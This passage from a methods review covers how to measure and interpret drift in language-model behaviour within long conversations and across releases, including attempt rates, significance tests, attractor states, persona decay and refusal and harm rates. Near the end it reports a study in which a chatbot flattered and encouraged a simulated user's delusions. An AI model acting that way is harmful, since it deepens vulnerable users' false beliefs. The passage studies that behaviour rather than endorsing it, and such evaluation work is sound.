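Şenol's first experiment did include a separate measure of willingness to answer. At each turn before the last, it recorded whether the model attempted an answer when shown only the user's messages but asked for more information when also shown its own replies. The average lag is the share of turns on which this happened. It is more useful for describing a failure than for predicting one. It only modestly predicted whether the model would still be asking for more information at the last turn, and the result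 from the second-to-last turn alone was a better predictor.

Anyone who reports a stability score for an agent should therefore also report the attempt rate and the accuracy on attempts at each stage of the conversation.

### Asking the same question in a fresh context

The most direct way to find out whether a conversation caused a failure is to ask the same question in a new one. The tester should do this on the same day and with the same settings, so that an update to the service cannot explain the difference. Each combination of replies points to a different cause:

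| Late in the conversation | In a new conversation | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Declines | Right | The conversation made the model refuse |
| Wrong | Right | The conversation lowered its accuracy |
| Declines | Declines | The model refuses this question anyway |
| Wrong | Wrong | The question is too hard, or the model has lost the ability |
| Right, but in a different manner | Right, in its usual manner | Its character changed, but not its ability on this question |

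A change in the model's character can also accompany a refusal or an error. To check for such a change, the tester can ask a few questions about character in both conversations. The tester should ask each question several times, each time in a separate copy of the long conversation. With an API, the tester only has to resend the saved messages with a different question at the end.

Suppose the tester in the invented example saved a 40-turn conversation and, after the change to the service, asked each of the 400 questions in its own copy of that conversation. The model attempted 240 questions and got 180 right, whereas in new conversations it had attempted 300 and got 237 right. The long conversation lowered the attempt rate from 75% to 60% and the accuracy on attempts from 79% to 75%. The share of all 400 questions answered correctly fell by 14.25 percentage points. By the same calculation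 as before, more refusals account for about 11.6 of those points and lower accuracy for the other 2.7. The tester would need to repeat the test with other conversations before concluding that long conversations generally have this effect.

Two further controls help find the cause. Using filler of the same length, as in the coding study, shows whether length alone is responsible. Removing the model's replies but keeping the user's messages, as Şenol did, shows whether the model does better without its own earlier text.

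Some questions, such as how many crates are left in a warehouse, make no sense without the earlier conversation. A new conversation must then include the necessary facts, either as the user's original messages or as a summary that the tester has checked. If the model succeeds with the summary but fails with the full history, the user can often continue in a new conversation that starts from the summary. Şenol expects summaries written by the model to work less well, because they may repeat its mistakes.

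## Finding whether drift has a direction

A tester who has found drift will usually want to know whether it has a direction, which could mean three things. The model may have changed mostly one way on something the tester can name, such as how often it attempts a question. It may keep changing that way from one test to the next. Or it may be approaching a particular state, such as the usual manner of an assistant, and stop changing when it gets there. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. For example, a model that refuses more after an update has changed in one direction, but the next update could reverse the change or have no effect on refusals.

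### Measures without a sign

Many measures of drift cannot show direction at all. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a simple one for comparing a service before and after an update:

*D* = *P*(*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*))

Here *g*(*x*) is the outcome of request *x*, such as answering it, declining it or passing it to a person, and *D* is the share of requests whose outcome changed. In the invented example, the model newly declined 85 questions and newly attempted 5, so *D* is 90 out of 400, or 22.5%. If 45 questions had changed each way, *D* would still be 22.5%, but the attempt rate would not have changed. A signed measure subtracts the two counts instead of adding them, giving a fall of 20 percentage points in the first case and zero in the second.

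Abbas and colleagues intend *D* only as a way to identify requests that need inspection, and they point out that a changed outcome may be an improvement.

Some outcomes change between runs even when the model stays the same. In the null test on the 400 questions, the unchanged model lost 22 right answers and gained 18, so 10% of outcomes changed while the net change was one point. Kaplan notes that Chen and colleagues saw the same thing in 2023, when a single version gave inconsistent answers 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another. Testers who report the share of changed outcomes should also report the share from a null test.

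Distances, such as the MMD between two samples of text or the cosine distance between two embeddings, don't show which way a model has changed. Suppose a provider releases three versions of a model, with a distance of 1 between the first and second and between the second and third. The third could be at a distance of 2 from the first, or identical to it. Measuring every version against the first would distinguish these cases, but two versions at the same distance from the first could still have changed in opposite ways. To find the direction, the tester has to choose a dimension in advance, such as the attempt rate or the projection onto the Assistant Axis, and record which way the model moved along it.

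### A coin-toss test for direction

McNemar's test on the paired replies is also a test of direction. Suppose *b* questions changed one way and *c* the other. If neither direction were more likely, each changed question would be like the toss of a fair coin. The expected number of heads in *b* + *c* tosses is (*b* + *c*)/2, with a standard deviation of √(*b* + *c*)/2, so the distance from an even split, in standard deviations, is

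*z* = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*)

Squaring *z* gives the usual χ² and removes the sign, so a tester who reports χ² should also report which count was larger.

| | Changed one way | Changed the other way | *z* | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to attempt (400 questions) | 85 newly declined | 5 newly attempted | 8.4 | 71 |
| Accuracy (295 questions attempted twice) | 22 lost | 20 gained | 0.3 | 0.1 |

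The update had a clear direction on willingness to answer, where the changes split 85 to 5. A fair coin would split 90 tosses at least that unevenly far less than once in a billion tries. The changes in accuracy split 22 to 20 and had no detectable direction, since a fair coin would split 42 tosses at least that unevenly about 88% of the time.

The coin-toss argument assumes that questions change independently, but a filter that starts blocking biology questions could change dozens of them at once. Even if the questions in this example always changed in blocks of ten, the χ² for attempts would still be significant, falling from 71 to about 7.

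Adding questions makes the tester more certain of the sign of this one change but does not help predict the next one, which requires results from more dates.

### Trends, random walks and returns to a mean

At least four histories could produce attempt rates of 95% and then 75%. In the formulas below, *y* is the attempt rate at each test and *e* is a random change.

| History | Formula | Possible attempt rates in five tests |
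|---|---|---|
| One lasting change | *y* moves once to a new level | 95%, 75%, 76%, 74%, 75% |
| Trend | *y*ₜ = α + β*t* + *e*ₜ | 95%, 75%, 56%, 34%, 15% |
| Random walk | *y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *e*ₜ | 95%, 75%, 82%, 66%, 71% |
| Return to a mean | *y*ₜ = μ + φ(*y*ₜ₋₁ − μ) + *e*ₜ | 95%, 75%, 88%, 93%, 94% |

In a trend, the rate changes by about β at every test. In a random walk, each change persists but does not help predict the next one. In a return to a mean, only a fraction φ of any departure from the long-run level μ remains at the next test.

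To tell a trend from a random walk, the tester should compare the average change between tests with its standard error. This is more reliable than fitting a straight line to the levels, because a random walk can spend a long time on one side of its starting point, which often gives the line a slope that looks significant. The standard error can also be used to estimate how many updates the tester needs. Suppose updates change a model's attempt rate by −1 point on average, with a standard deviation of 4 points. By the rule of 2.8 standard errors, the tester would need (2.8 × 4)², or about 125, updates to have an 80% chance of detecting that average.

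A return to a mean shows up in the relation between the current level and the next change:

*y*ₜ₊₁ − *y*ₜ = *a* + *b**y*ₜ + *e*ₜ

The slope *b* is zero in a random walk and negative in a series that returns to a mean, where high values tend to be followed by falls. The expected change in such a series is zero at −*a*/*b*. Short random walks also tend to produce a negative slope by chance, so the standard check, the Dickey–Fuller test, requires a *t* statistic below about −2.9 in a long series instead of the usual −1.6. Measurement noise produces a negative slope too, because if this month's figure is too high by chance, next month's will probably be lower. For a model that never changes, measured with independent noise each time, the expected slope in a long series is exactly −1.

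Measurements on two dates give only one change, which is not enough to calculate an average change with a standard error, or a slope. For example, *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) tested whether models favour people with an elite education when deciding how much to invest. It repeated each model's run only once, five weeks later for the 2026 models, so it could not estimate how much results vary between runs. The standard deviation of Claude's answers rose from 38,000 to 65,000 euros, which the paper treats as instability rather than drift.

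### Does drift in a conversation level off?

A conversation supplies a new measurement at every turn, so researchers can study its course more easily than that of a series of updates. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, questioned the common view that a model strays further from its instructions the longer a conversation lasts. At each turn they compared a model's probabilities for the next tokens with those of GPT-4.1, given the same conversation. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. They described its course with a recurrence:

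*D*ₜ₊₁ = *D*ₜ + *g*(*D*ₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ

The term *g* is the systematic change at each turn, η is limited random variation, and δ is the effect of any reminder of the original goal. If *g* lowers the divergence when it is high and raises it when it is low, the divergence settles around an equilibrium *D*\*, where the average change is zero. Reminders should lower that equilibrium.

In one task, models rewrote a passage for eight turns. They had to use exactly three bullet points, a formal tone and 100 to 200 words, while the user increasingly pressed for a chattier style. In another, models played customers of a shop or an airline. The divergence went up and down in both tasks but did not keep growing. For the rewriting task, the researchers fitted the same line as above, with these results:

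| Model | Slope *b* without reminders | *D*\* without reminders | Slope *b* with reminders | *D*\* with reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.96 | 1.8 | −1.25 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.05 | 14.8 | −1.01 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.43 | 20.4 | −2.44 | 17.6 |

Dongre and colleagues interpret the negative slopes as a restoring force that pulls the model back. But several slopes are close to −1, which independent noise around a fixed level would also produce. Eight turns give only seven changes, too few to distinguish the two explanations. The slope of −2.44 cannot describe a stable equilibrium, because each departure from it would be followed by one 1.44 times as large in the opposite direction. The study is therefore better evidence that the divergence stayed within limits for eight turns than that anything pulled it back.

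In the rewriting task, the reminders lowered the equilibrium for the smaller Llama but raised it slightly for the larger one. In the customer conversations, they lowered the average divergence of all three models tested by 6% to 12%, and a judge's ratings of how well the replies fitted the customer's goal and character rose by 16% to 27%.

Using KL divergence from GPT-4.1 limits what the study can show about direction. Llama may start far from GPT-4.1 and stay there because it is a different model. KL divergence also measures only the size of a difference, so Llama could be equally far from GPT-4.1 at two turns even if it was too formal at one and too casual at the other.

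### Where conversations end up

If drift leads to a particular state, called an attractor, conversations with different starting points should end close together. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, cite an example from Anthropic in which two copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to exchanges of symbols in more than 90% of their conversations.

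Ko and Geiping had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics, usually for 20 turns. They turned each reply into an embedding and subtracted the average for its topic, so the result reflected the manner of the reply more than its subject. When two copies of the same model debated, their replies started in roughly the same region whichever model was used, then moved to different regions for different models. The pattern was similar when neither copy had a side to defend, and repeated runs of the same model ended in similar places.

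The researchers also scored how separate these end regions were. For each model, they divided the average squared distance to the nearest other model's final replies by the spread of the model's own final replies. All eight models scored above 1, which the researchers took as a sign of separation. But the score cannot fall below 1, because the distance between two groups already includes the spread within each. Two equally spread groups with the same centre would score 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that. The repeated runs are more convincing evidence than this score that each model has its own end region.

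When two different models debated, their final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than when each had debated a copy of itself. This may be partly because both replies came from the same conversation and addressed the same arguments. The influence was also unequal. Along the line between the two models' usual end points, Claude Haiku moved 27% of the way towards its partner's and GPT-4.1 nano moved 67%. Claude Haiku often commented on the debate itself, and its partners began to do so more often.

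The models' opinions on the topics did not all move in the same direction. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to become more neutral whichever side they had to defend, and some GPT models assigned to oppose a proposal came to support it. Grok stayed strongly in favour. An attractor in the style of replies therefore does not imply an attractor in the views they express.

The model's own default behaviour is a better-defined destination for drift. Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, told three models to be either sarcastic or cold and had each reply to 100 scripted conversations of 100 turns. They also ran each model without a persona. The user's messages were the same every time, so they could not cause differences between personas. A judge model scored each reply from 1 to 7 on five traits. The researchers tracked the scores, which show the direction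 of any change, and their distance from the default model's scores at the same turn, which shows only the size of the gap.

| Model and persona | Change in the persona's traits over 100 turns | Distance from default, early | Distance from default, late |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, sarcastic | Inappropriate communication −2.91 | 2.78 | 1.16 |
| GPT-4o-mini, sarcastic | Inappropriate communication −3.00 | 2.84 | 1.12 |
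| Gemini 2.5 Flash, sarcastic | Inappropriate communication −0.15 | 3.80 | 3.65 |
| DeepSeek-V3, cold | Empathic language +0.82 | 2.71 | 1.96 |
| GPT-4o-mini, cold | Empathic language +0.63 | 2.61 | 2.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, cold | Empathic language +0.48 | 2.97 | 2.51 |

Every row shows movement towards the default, but Gemini kept almost all of its sarcasm. The movement was about twice as large in conversations about money, medicine and mental health as in those about entertainment.

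The study comes closest to showing a destination because it has both kinds of measure, but its models may have been drifting towards friendliness rather than the default. Both personas began less friendly than the default, so any move towards the default was also a move towards friendliness. Testing a persona friendlier than the default would separate the two explanations. If it became less friendly over time, the default would be the likely destination. If it stayed as friendly or became friendlier, the models may be drifting towards friendliness. The software also used a sliding window for the long conversations, which may have affected how well the personas lasted.

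Reani and colleagues found that models drifted back to their default, whereas Lu and colleagues found that models drifted away from theirs when users talked about emotional problems or AI consciousness. These results are compatible, because Lu's models had no persona to lose in those conversations. The direction of drift therefore seems to depend on where the model starts and what the user talks about. The three studies in this part use similar terms for different measurements. Dongre and colleagues measured distance from another model, Ko and Geiping measured where replies ended up in an embedding space, and Reani and colleagues measured particular traits. The model did not keep moving further away in any of the three, but a model can also settle at a bad level. In Şenol's long conversations, accuracy after turn 20 was only about 10%.

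### Direction across releases

Companies might be moving their models in a common direction from one release to the next, for example towards fewer refusals. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* tested models from four companies, and later a successor of each, on the same 726 prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. Half the prompts included images. Several people rated every reply for harm and marked any that simply declined. The percentages below come from the paper's counts of those ratings.

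| Earlier and later model | Ratings that marked a refusal | Ratings that found any harm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 62.8% → 0.4% | 19% → 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → 4.5 | 12.9% → 1.4% | 11% → 19% |
| Pixtral 12B → Pixtral Large | 2.1% → 0.8% | 62% → 55% |
| Qwen VL Plus → Qwen Omni | 31.1% → 40.0% | 39% → 34% |

Refusals fell in three pairs and rose in one. If a coin toss decided the direction of each pair, at least three of the four would move in the same direction 62.5% of the time, so this is no evidence of a common direction. Even four out of four would happen by chance one time in eight. The large number of ratings makes the change within each pair more certain, but a comparison of directions across pairs still has only four data points.

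Fewer refusals did not always mean more harm. Pixtral's successor refused less and also produced less harm. GPT-5 almost never refused outright, but 73% of its ratings were for replies that engaged with the prompt harmlessly. A change in a model's refusal rate therefore does not show whether the model has become more or less harmful.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Different groups of people rated the earlier and later models. Some of the successors were also different kinds of product, so the change may reflect size or design as much as company policy. The text also contradicts the paper's tables in places. For example, it describes Claude as the family that refused most in both rounds, although GPT-4o refused most in the first round and Qwen Omni in the second.

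Other comparisons of releases show changes in different directions, even within one company. Claude Opus 4.7 refused more biology prompts than version 4.6, while the later Claude Sonnet compared here refused fewer harmful prompts than the earlier one. The newer of the two Mistral-Small releases was much more willing to act. In 2023, GPT-4 became less willing to answer opinion questions, but GPT-3.5 became slightly more willing. These tests used different questions, so counting the increases and decreases would not establish a trend.

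A model can also change between releases. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how ChatGPT-5 responded over 20 turns to a simulated user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. They counted harmful behaviour, such as flattery and encouraging the delusion, and helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help. In August 2025, an earlier benchmark called SpiralBench had found roughly ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour. When they used the same API name in October, they found roughly the reverse ratio. GPT-4o's results stayed about the same, so it is less likely that a difference in the test caused the whole reversal.

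The direction of that change was clear and welcome. But two dates aren't enough to tell whether it was a single update, part of a longer improvement or a change that later reversed. Averaging over a conversation can also hide direction. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often in the chat product, but at different points in the conversation, with GPT-4o's suggestions peaking at the fourth turn.

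A survey of many more models would be a better basis for finding a common direction. Kaplan mentions one by Naser (2026), which traced changes in moral values across released editions of 14 models, but does not report a shared direction from it. Kaplan also observes that none of these studies of deployed models reports the smallest change its test could detect. Kaplan's own fine-tuned models moved further as the harmful share of their training data rose, but that result does not show how a model drifts over time.

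On this evidence, drift often has a clear direction in a single model on a single measure, but there is no good evidence that models share a direction. The closest thing to a shared pattern is that unfriendly personas drift back towards the default, but this finding rests on three models and was very weak in one of the six cases. For releases, minimal evidence of a shared direction would be at least six independent model families all moving the same way on the same fixed questions. By the coin-toss calculation, six families would all move the same way by chance about 3% of the time.
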